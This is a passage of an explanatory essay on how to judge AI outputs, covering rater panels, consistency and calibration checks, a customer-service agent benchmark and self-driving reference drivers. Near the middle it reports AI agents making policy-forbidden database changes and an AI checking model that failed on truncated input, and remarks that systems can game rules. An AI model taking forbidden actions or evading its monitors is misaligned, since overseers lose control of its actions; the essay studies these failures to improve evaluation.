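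Reed also explained that an objective standard is useful because it treats all bidders equally, makes the law more predictable, and avoids the delay of proving what particular people had in mind. These are also good reasons for an evaluator of AI systems to fix a standard in advance. But Reed's solution depends on having a court. He quoted an earlier judge, Lord Radcliffe, who said that the spokesman of the reasonable man "is and must be the court itself". If a company that sells an AI assistant appoints its own staff as that spokesman, it replaces the judgement of five clinicians with that of a few employees.

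Courts have authority partly because they are independent of the parties, publish their reasons and allow appeals. A clinic can imitate this on a small scale. Its five clinicians would give evidence about what clinicians accept and why. A named person with no stake in the assistant would decide in advance how much support an answer needs, hear objections and publish their reasons. This meets Reed's objection to treating witnesses as the standard while still using the panel.

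### Raters chosen because they agree

Even a careful definition of reasonableness can become circular again when a clinic picks its raters. Suppose two of the five clinicians, Dunn and Evans, were the minority on all 20 messages that split three to two, and one or the other was the only dissenter on 20 of the 25 messages that split four to one. The manager concludes that both are unreliable and drops them.

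| | All five clinicians | Without Dunn and Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a unanimous answer | 55 | 95 |
| Average agreement between two clinicians | 78% | 97% |
| Messages on which the assistant matches the majority | 80 | 80 |

The remaining three agree on 95 messages and split two to one on the other five, so average agreement is (95 + 5 × ⅓) / 100, or about 97%. The panel now looks far more reliable, but the majority answer hasn't changed on any message, so the manager has the same gold labels as at the start.

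Dunn and Evans may have been careless, or they may have been the only two with emergency training and right about all 40 messages. Their ratings would be the same either way, so dropping them would raise agreement by the same amount. The increase is therefore no evidence that the majority was right. Dropping them would also distort the comparison with the assistant. The assistant's agreement with a single clinician was two percentage points below the clinicians' agreement with one another, and without Dunn and Evans it would be more than 15 points below. An assistant that always copied the majority would look better than before, even though its ratings had not changed.

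The clinic may still remove raters for reasons that do not depend on their verdicts. It could drop a clinician who answers the same message differently the second time, or who misses most of the planted warning signs. It should set these rules before it sees anyone's ratings and publish the results with and without the removed raters.

Statisticians have a subtler way to use agreement. Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory*, describe a method that pools raters' answers, estimates how competent each rater is and gives more weight to the competent ones. Raters and answers define each other here, yet the calculation can yield real information. Suppose three clinicians answer a yes-or-no question about many messages, and the messages have correct answers that nobody has recorded. Each clinician is equally accurate on both kinds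 of message, and they make mistakes independently. Let p₁ be the share that the first clinician gets right, let q₁ = 2p₁ − 1, and define q₂ and q₃ in the same way. If A₁₂ is how often the first two agree, then:

2A₁₂ − 1 = q₁ × q₂

The three pairs of clinicians give three equations with three unknowns, so each clinician's accuracy can be calculated without an answer key. If the first two agree on 82% of messages and each agrees with the third on 74%, the equations give an accuracy of 90% for each of the first two and 80% for the third.

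But the equations have a second solution, in which the first two clinicians are right 10% of the time and the third 20%. Both solutions fit because swapping right and wrong answers throughout leaves the agreement between raters unchanged. To rule out the second, the evaluator has to assume that the raters are mostly right, which is what a sceptic disputes.

The method also depends on raters making mistakes independently. If the first two clinicians trained together and shared more of their errors, they might agree on 95% of messages while each remained only 90% accurate. The method would then estimate their accuracy at 97% and lower its estimate for the third clinician from 80% to 75%. Weller and Mann tested the model on 1,200 simulated data sets and found its estimates robust even when raters were better at recognising one kind of case than the other. That is a different problem from shared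 mistakes, which can inflate the estimated accuracy of the raters who share them.

### Expertise without an answer key

A rater's own answers can also provide evidence about their skill. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that experts must do at least two things: respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. They combine these into an index:

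CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is usually calculated as the variance between a rater's answers to different cases, and inconsistency as the variance between their answers to the same case on different occasions. Suppose a clinician rates the urgency of three messages from one to ten, then rates them again a week later, giving 2 and 3, 5 and 5, and 9 and 8. Discrimination is 18.2 (the mean square between messages) and inconsistency is 0.33 (the mean square within them), so the index, which is their ratio, is about 55. A colleague who gives 3 and 6, 5 and 4, and 6 and 8 has an index of 1.8.

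Weiss and Shanteau found in two studies that the index distinguished experts from non-experts. It avoids the circularity because it is calculated from each rater's own verdicts, without comparing them with anyone else's. But it doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. A clinician who got the scale backwards and rated the most urgent messages lowest would also score 55. A program that judged urgency by the number of words in a message would give the same message the same rating every time, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite.

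Lee (2012) objects that measures of this kind still depend on known answers to the questions about discrimination, and that repeating questions takes time. The formula contains no correct answers, but whoever chooses the messages has to know that some are more urgent than others. If all the messages were equally urgent, a good clinician would score badly for treating them alike. The clinic can sensibly use the index to find raters who contradict themselves, then look for other evidence that the rest are competent.

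### A judge tested on labels that shaped it

Rawls also excluded judgements made by consciously applying the principle under test, because judgements that a principle produced cannot give it independent support. For the same reason, an AI judge's judgements cannot support a principle if the AI reached them by applying it.

Suppose the clinic writes 20 versions of its judge's instructions and tests each on the same 100 messages. Every version would match the panel on 75% of messages in the long run, but some will score higher on these 100 by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will match on about 83 messages. The clinic keeps that version and reports 83% agreement. On new messages, agreement will fall back to around 75%, because the clinic chose the judge and measured its agreement using the same panel labels.

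Testing on new messages corrects for that luck but doesn't remove all of the circularity. If the same five clinicians label both the old and the new messages, a judge that has learned their habits will still do well, which shows only that it can imitate those five people. To find out whether it applies a standard that other clinicians share, the clinic needs new clinicians to label the new messages.

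Written guidance creates a related problem. If clinicians and the AI judge both follow a rule that calf pain without swelling can wait, they will agree on the sore calf, but their agreement only shows that both can follow the rule. For at least some messages, the clinic should ask clinicians for their own judgement before they have seen the rule.

### When the technology changes the observers

The technology being judged may have shaped even a fresh panel's expectations. American lawyers have discussed a similar worry for decades. Since *Katz v United States* (1967), police surveillance has counted as a search, which usually requires a warrant, if it invades an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. But what the courts allow may shape how much privacy people expect. In *Smith v Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined a government that announced on television that officers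 would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, so the searches would no longer invade any expectation. The Court said that judges in such a case should ask what people ought to be able to expect.

In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz distinguish two kinds of circularity. In the first, judges decide what people can reasonably expect by consulting only earlier rulings. In the second, judges consult public opinion, but the public took its opinion from those rulings. The second kind arises only if people's expectations follow the law. Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether they do, which nobody had properly done before.

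Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans just before and just after *Riley v California* (2014), and again one and two years later. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was unanimous, surprising and widely reported, so it had a better chance than most of changing people's minds. Expectations of privacy rose slightly, but only among the 40% of participants who had heard of the decision, and only on the exact question the Court had decided. The rise had disappeared a year later.

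This is good evidence that one prominent ruling does not reset public expectations, but weaker evidence about AI's effects. Most people hear about a court ruling once or twice, while a clinician may see thousands of an assistant's answers in a year. *Riley* also gave people more privacy, whereas the usual fear is that they will get used to having less. And AI can influence even experts in the short term, as in the study where incorrect suggestions misled experienced radiologists reading mammograms. Whether such effects last and build up is a separate question.

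Donelson, in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, argues that the real concern was always the broader one that courts might refuse protection based on improperly reduced expectations of privacy, whatever had reduced them. Showing that one cause is weak does not remove that danger. He proposes that courts stop asking whether the particular person expected privacy and ask only whether the expectation would be reasonable.

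Now suppose that the assistant always answers "self-care" for a patient who has had a cough and a fever for a week. Four of the clinic's five clinicians reject that answer at first, but two years later four of the five accept it. The assistant's score has risen although its answers have not changed. The clinicians may have learned from seeing these patients recover, in which case their new standard is an improvement, or they may have got used to the answer.

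If the clinic kept the original ratings, it can look for evidence of which explanation is right. It can give the same messages to clinicians who have never used the assistant, and check how many patients with similar symptoms later needed hospital treatment. If these clinicians still reject "self-care" and the patients did no better than before, habit is the more likely explanation. Clinicians who haven't used such an assistant will be harder to find as more hospitals adopt them, so the clinic should collect its first ratings before it introduces the assistant.

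### Which forms are fatal?

The circular definition fails if nothing outside it identifies either the reasonable observers or the reasonable outputs. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the panel would still be judged only by its own standard. A clinic avoids this by specifying its raters' training, attention and independence, and by accepting that outcomes and stated reasons can show the raters to be wrong.

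Choosing raters for their agreement, or testing a judge on the labels that shaped it, also invalidates the claims that people usually base on the results. The clinic can avoid both problems by excluding raters under rules that don't depend on their verdicts, and by using new messages and new clinicians for the final test.

Changed expectations are still in dispute, because the evidence from privacy law covers only one way they might change. Careful records can show that clinicians have become more tolerant, but someone still has to decide whether they should have.

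Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether acceptance makes an answer reasonable or is only evidence that it is. For most messages, a clinic can run the same test on either view. The difference matters when every clinician accepts an answer and later research shows that they all overlooked a danger described in the message. The answer was reasonable at the time if acceptance is the standard, but if reasons are the standard, the clinicians and the assistant that agreed with them were all wrong.

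## What do formal criteria catch that panels miss, and what do they miss?

If all five clinicians can overlook the same danger, the invented clinic also needs formal criteria, which are explicit rules or calculations that don't depend on the clinicians' opinion of each message. Consistency checks compare a system's answers with one another. Calibration compares the probabilities it states with what later happened. Rule checks compare its answers with written instructions, and state checks look at what it has changed. For example, the assistant might tell a patient that it has booked an appointment when it hasn't. A clinician who reads the conversation will probably approve it, but a program that checks the appointment book will find that the appointment is missing.

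### Answers that do not fit together

Panels usually judge one message at a time, so they rarely notice when two answers conflict. For example, the assistant might answer "emergency" for the woman with the sore calf, but "doctor this week" for a copy of her message that also mentions swelling. Clinicians who saw only one version might accept either answer. But swelling makes a clot more likely, so the second answer should be at least as urgent as the first. To find such conflicts, the clinic can add warning signs to all 100 messages and have a program list every case in which the answer becomes less urgent.

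In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checks like this for AI systems that may be better than their human judges. Each check compares a system's answers to related inputs whose true answers must also be related in a known way. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to the game, so Leela should rate every version the same. Its ratings run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In about 180 of 200,000 random positions of this kind, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. Even a beginner can see that at least one rating in each of these cases is badly wrong, including when no human expert knows the right one.

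Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced, whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects. They then altered the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse.

These checks rely on every question having a true answer, so if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. A question about urgency may have more than one acceptable answer, so each of the assistant's answers about the calf might be acceptable for its own message. The conflict would then show only that the assistant didn't apply the same standard to both. That is still a fault, because the patient with more warning signs would wait longer.

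Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because a search can miss conflicts. When Fluri and colleagues deliberately searched for positions where Leela's evaluations would conflict, they found up to nine times as many large failures as with a random search.

### A bet that cannot lose

Probabilities allow a more exact test. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that a patient will need hospital treatment within a week and, when asked separately, 0.5 that she will not. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens, a bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one of the two events must happen, so the bettor pays out 1 and gains 0.1 either way.

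A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) writes the forecaster's total payoff as:

Π = Σ sⱼ(1ⱼ − qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the stated probability of event j, sⱼ is the stake on it, and 1ⱼ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. With a stake of 1 on each ticket, Π is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 in either case. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the laws of probability.

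Doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so comparing forecasters requires a common scale. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to 1, which makes the guaranteed gain in the example 0.05. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a logarithmic measure that gives more weight to errors near certainty. On that scale, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.06, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1.

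A system that always outputs 0.5 passes this test perfectly. The probabilities it gives that an event will happen and that it won't always add up to 1, and its answer stays the same however the question is worded. But the clinic can't learn anything about a patient from that answer, because it is the same for every patient.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They ran ten kinds of consistency check on models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

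Less consistent models generally had worse Brier scores, with overall correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The correlation varied widely between individual checks. A check on conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. The check in the betting example correlated at 0.60 on those questions but at −0.36 on questions from news articles, where models that failed it more tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and they acknowledge that stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

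Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They asked each model for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges, for 100 stock-date pairs. The guaranteed gain per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the real returns during training, which would make their forecasts look more accurate than they should.

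The inconsistency also depended on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B normally received each question in a separate session. When it received all 14 questions about a stock together, the inconsistency almost disappeared. It grew when an irrelevant remark was added, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". An evaluator who asks related questions together may therefore learn mainly that the model can make its numbers consistent when it sees the questions side by side.

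Making a system more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove conflicts. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its Brier score. Gains on one check can also come with losses on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on forecasting reduced its consistency violations by 15% overall, but increased them by 46% on pairs of an event and its negation.

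A consistency check can reveal that two forecasts conflict, but not which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning an election by at least one percentage point at 40%, and by at least five at 50%. These can't both be right, because any win by five points is also a win by at least one. Setting both to 45% removes the conflict. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate, but the pair is still more accurate overall, with the combined squared error falling from 0.04 to 0.025.

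A forecaster's reasons may help correct inconsistent forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts by GPT-5.1 and reconcile them. On 1,587 questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced consistency violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. They also tried a language model without special training, which removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

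### Calibration against later outcomes

A system is calibrated if events it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Unlike consistency checks, calibration checks require knowing the outcomes. As with consistency, a system can be calibrated without its probabilities being useful.

Suppose five of the clinic's 100 patients turn out to need hospital treatment. One forecaster gives every patient a probability of 5%. Another gives 20% to 20 patients, four of whom need treatment, and 1.25% to the other 80, one of whom does. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the clinic decide whom to call first. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.0475 for the first and 0.0419 for the second, so the clinic should report the Brier score alongside calibration.

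Small samples make calibration hard to check. Even if 20% is exactly right for that group of 20 patients, anywhere from one to seven of them might easily need treatment.

Outcomes can also be missing, or the forecast can affect them. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a suspect is in jail, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. At the clinic, a patient whom the assistant sends to hospital may recover because of the treatment there, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. The clinic should therefore record what the hospital's doctors found as well as how the patient fared.

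### Four ways to score a customer-service agent

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares AI judges, a state check and a very simple rule with human labels. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, must follow a written policy and can change the company's database. Im ran 2,160 conversations with two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The agent cancels it even though the policy forbids this, and the conversation ends politely.

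Im scored every conversation in four ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a gold label. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. A second version of the judge also receives the policy. The fourth method, here called the write check, is a short program that tests only whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The AI judge passed the forbidden cancellation, while the benchmark's scoring and the write check failed it.

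The AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it evaluated the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. To find out which was right, Im and a colleague each labelled 120 conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. They answered three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

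The table shows how often each evaluator matched the final human labels on each question. Im weighted these percentages to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last two columns are unweighted counts from the 120. The judges in the table read the full conversations, while the judge in the main experiment saw shortened versions of the long ones.

| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about the database | Wrong database decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
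|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 40 | 9 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 68.0% | 58.1% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 67.1% | 59.8% | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 46.0% | 55.7% | 51 | 40 |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 0 | 0 |

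GPT-4.1 mini did little better than approving everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger, newer model, caught most of the wrong decisions. Giving it the policy made it so strict that it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The benchmark's scoring matched the humans most closely on two of the three questions, but it also failed some good conversations, nine in all.

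The write check missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Im stresses that the check caught all 11 of the forbidden changes that the humans confirmed, while GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy passed six of them. But these 11 cases were defined partly by a change where the benchmark expected none, which is exactly what the check looks for. It could not have missed any of them, so its record on all 53 wrong decisions is a fairer test.

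The write check also relies on someone having already decided whether a request should lead to a change, which is the hardest question. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. But at a real airline, one customer may be entitled to cancel and the next may not, so someone would still have to apply the policy to each of them.

### Why two people disagreed about a written policy

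The two human raters disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. The policy question was the hardest. Although both raters were reading the same document, they at first agreed on the answer in only 78 conversations. They then met and decided that when an agent breaks a rule and later corrects itself, only the state at the end of the conversation should count.

After the meeting, the two raters independently answered the policy question again and agreed on 89 conversations. Cohen's kappa barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31, because both raters now said "yes" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.49 to 0.63. Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595 on the same answers, so whether the meeting seems to have helped depends on which coefficient is used.

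Im attributes the difficulty to the question requiring a rater to interpret the document, work out what the agent should have done, and assess how things turned out. No automatic evaluator did better on this question than always answering "yes". The evidence is limited because the two raters were Im and a colleague at the same company, and all the AI judges came from OpenAI.

Im also tested safeguards in which another language model checked each change before the agent made it. Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations. The safeguards did not significantly reduce these rates. In one conversation, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status. The software had given it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status came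 at character 950.

Gilpin (2018) proposed in *Reasonableness Monitors* that each part of a machine should explain the behaviour of the parts around it, and that a missing explanation would be evidence of a fault. In Im's example, the monitor's own information was faulty, so a company also has to test its monitors.

### When the whole panel rejects the right answer

If every panel member rejects a correct answer, any method that scores answers against the panel will count it as a failure, because it matches no member's answer and lies outside the acceptable range. The clinic needs other evidence to tell it apart from an ordinary mistake.

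A proof is the strongest kind of formal criterion. In 1990, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and the player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other two doors, never the one with the car, and offers a switch. Vos Savant said the player should accept. Thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong. But the first choice is right only one time in three, so switching wins the other two times. Anyone who doubts this can play the game a few hundred times and count the wins.

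Medical outcomes give a less certain answer. Say the assistant chooses "emergency" for a message that all five clinicians would assign to self-care, and the hospital finds a clot. One such case proves little, because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would also have been right about this patient. The clinic has to collect many of these disagreements. Suppose doctors found a serious illness in 20 of 200 patients whom only the assistant considered urgent, and in two of 200 similar patients whom nobody considered urgent. The assistant would then probably have noticed something that the clinicians miss. These outcomes would establish the risk, but not whether it justifies a night in the emergency department.

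Experiments are easier when the assistant is more cautious than the clinicians. The clinic could offer an extra examination to a random half of the patients whom only the assistant rates as urgent, because the main downside is some wasted trips. If the assistant's answer is "self-care" and every clinician's is "emergency", few ethics committees would let the clinic follow the assistant. The clinic could instead follow the clinicians and compare the assistant's recorded answer with what the hospital finds.

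Some answers can't yet be shown to be right or wrong, including forecasts about distant events and judgements about values, such as how much risk a patient should accept to avoid a week of pain. Consistency checks can still find problems in distant forecasts. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar found inconsistent forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. But the checks can only provide evidence against a forecast, because a consistent one may still be wrong.

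Until it has better evidence, the clinic can examine the assistant's reasons, as English courts have been able to examine an expert's since *Bolitho*. If the assistant points to a symptom in the message that all five clinicians overlooked, they can check the message and reconsider. If it gives no reason that anyone can check, the clinic should record the answer as unconfirmed and follow the panel. The assistant may still be right, but the clinic would have no good grounds for relying on it.

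### What each method costs and covers

| | Human panel | Formal criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rises with every item | Lies mostly in writing the rule and any labels it needs |
| Coverage | Any fault that a rater notices, but only in the items they read | Every item, but only the faults that the rule describes |
| Openness to gaming | Polite or confident wording can win approval | A system can satisfy the rule without doing the task |
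| New cases | Raters can respond to something nobody expected | The rule may not apply, or may give a bad answer |
| Need for interpretation | At every rating | When someone writes the rule and decides which cases it covers |

State checks can take a lot of work to prepare. The write check in Im's study made no model calls, but the benchmark's designers had already worked out whether a change was due for each of the 90 tasks. The benchmark's own scoring also needed the correct final database. By comparison, having GPT-5.6 Sol judge the 120 conversations with and without the policy cost Im about $7.

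Gaming is a bigger danger once developers train a system on the checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or using an adversary to find ones the system will probably fail. The clinic could also keep some checks secret from the company that sells the assistant.

The clinic can run its formal checks on every message and send the failures to a clinician, who decides whether the assistant or the rule is at fault. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the messages that passed, because only a reader can find a fault that no rule describes. If they find the same fault several times, the clinic can write a rule for it.

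### Who writes the rules?

Every rule contains somebody's judgement of what is reasonable. Paleka and colleagues had to choose how much inconsistency counts as a failure, and set the limit at the equivalent of giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. The clinic's rule that chest pain with breathlessness always means "emergency" reflects a judgement that avoiding a few deaths is worth many unnecessary trips. For formal driving rules, someone has to choose how hard to assume the car in front might brake.

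The laws of probability depend least on opinion. If a system gives a 0.6 probability that a patient has a clot and 0.5 that the patient doesn't, it has made an error whatever raters believe about clots. But how strictly to apply these laws is a practical choice. Paleka and colleagues note that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

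Formal criteria still depend on human judgement, but they apply it in a better way. The people who write a rule make their decisions before they see the case, others can read and criticise those decisions, and the rule applies to every patient in the same way. A panel's standard is harder to inspect because it is spread over hundreds of separate ratings. The drawback of a rule is that any mistake in it also applies to every patient.

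Detailed scoring rubrics fall between a panel and a formal rule. A rubric divides one broad verdict into narrower questions, with instructions for answering each. Under Im's labelling guideline, for example, raters had to rely only on the evidence in front of them and answer three questions separately and in order: what the policy permits, whether its conditions were met, and what the agent did. The guideline also had rules for five kinds of exception.

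Even with this guidance, the two raters disagreed on 80 of their 360 answers. While settling the disagreements, they added a rule that an agent must still carry out a request if the customer confirms it and then ends the conversation. The rule applied to seven conversations. An amended rubric therefore needs testing on new messages and with new clinicians, as an AI judge does.

Adding up points can also hide a serious error. If the clinic's rubric gave one point for each of ten qualities, an answer could earn nine for things like tone, clarity and completeness and still tell a patient with chest pain to stay at home. A few criteria therefore need to be mandatory, so that failing any one of them fails the whole answer.

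Im proposes turning each clause of a policy into a check that a program can run, and marking the parts that remain open to interpretation. If the clinic did the same with its rubric, a program could check whether the advice says when to seek help, while clinicians would decide whether a two-day wait is tolerable. Measuring agreement separately for each line of the rubric would then help distinguish misreadings of the message from differences of judgement.

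## How do driving regulators test for a careful and competent driver?

Regulators who approve self-driving cars have to tell manufacturers in advance what will pass. An international regulation compares these cars with a "competent and careful" human driver, and British law uses the phrase "careful and competent". Regulators and engineers have tried to make this standard testable by simulating such a driver on a computer, writing a formula for safe distances, and asking the public what careful driving looks like.

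Suppose an automated car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A car 23 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), begins to move into its path at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Engineers call this a cut-in. If the automated car hits the other one, the regulator has to decide whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash.

### Two simulated drivers

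UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways and similar roads. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). Annex 3 describes two simulated drivers as guidance on which crashes a competent and careful human could prevent. The scenarios are cut-ins, sudden braking by the car in front, and cut-outs, in which the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower one. An evaluator replays an event with a simulated driver in the automated car's place. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car should have avoided it too.

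The first simulated driver, here called the threshold model, does not respond to a car in the next lane until that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. It brakes only if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. Its braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

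In the example, the other car leaves the 0.375-metre zone after 0.375 seconds, so the model starts to brake 1.525 seconds after the first sideways movement. By then the gap has shrunk from 23 metres to 7.75 metres. The model needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 18 km/h. By this standard, the crash was not preventable, but it would have been preventable if the gap had started at 25 metres.

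The second simulated driver, the fuzzy model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous instead of simply safe or unsafe. It brakes harder as the danger grows, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds, but this can be counted from the first sideways movement. In the example, it would begin to brake with 15.5 metres left. Even at 4 m/s² it needs only about 14 metres, so it avoids the crash.

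The two models therefore give different results on whether this crash was preventable, although both are supposed to represent a competent and careful driver. The regulation includes both as guidance, so a verdict could depend on which one the authority consulted.

### How the models compare with real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested which model drives more like a person by replaying 38 real cut-ins that had nearly ended in a crash. The recordings came from SHRP2, an American study that equipped the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers with cameras and radar. The researchers used the video to work out the other car's path. They then removed the human driver's reaction, kept the driver's car at a constant speed from that point, and used each model to determine when the car would brake, while the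 other car followed its original path.

With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The human drivers had avoided all of them.

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share of events in which braking began while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

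The threshold model did not brake in four events, none of which led to a crash, so its figures for timing and position cover the other 34. It braked later than the human in 27 of those 34. The fuzzy model braked earlier than the human in 28 of all 38 events.

All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The threshold model takes the same time to react however fast the other car is moving, and Olleja and colleagues attribute its crashes to this. They conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful.

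The case against the threshold model is stronger. Olleja and colleagues believe that their drivers were average or slightly worse, partly because two thirds were under 35, so a careful and competent model should have reacted earlier than they did. The true crash rate is uncertain, because three crashes in 24 dangerous events are compatible with a rate from about 3% to 32%. The model's half-second delay relative to the drivers may also be exaggerated. The researchers timed each human reaction from the moment the car decelerated at 0.2 m/s², which a driver can cause by easing off the accelerator, but timed the model's reaction from the moment it requested braking. This difference in timing cannot explain the crashes.

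The fuzzy model's early reactions are harder to judge, since a careful driver should react earlier than an average one. But the model braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one event for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Mattas and colleagues of ordinary German motorway traffic, in which the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking. A driver who did this would annoy passengers and could surprise the driver behind.

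If the reference driver reacts too slowly, a regulator may excuse a crash that most people would have avoided. If it brakes whenever a nearby car drifts slightly, it may already have slowed down when a real cut-in follows, so it avoids crashes that no human could. The regulator would then hold manufacturers to a stricter standard than the one in the regulation. Olleja and colleagues therefore want developers to test reference drivers on crashes and near-crashes as well as everyday traffic, and to compare the timing of their braking with people's in addition to counting crashes.

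The study's sample leaves out drivers who steered to avoid a crash, because the models can only brake. It probably also leaves out many who slowed down so early that they never had to brake hard, because SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by looking for harsh manoeuvres. The missing drivers may include the most careful ones, so the study is better evidence of how people handle emergencies than of how they avoid them.

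### A formula for keeping a safe distance

A regulator could write down what safe driving requires instead of simulating a human driver. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed it in 2017. RSS aims to guarantee that if every driver follows its rules, there will be no crashes of the kinds it covers. If such a crash happens, someone must have broken a rule, and the rules can be used to identify who did.

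The rule for following another car gives a minimum distance:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers during its response time, ρ, if it is accelerating at a. The third term is the distance it then travels while braking at b. The last term is the distance in which the car in front could stop if it braked at B, the hardest braking assumed in the rule. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

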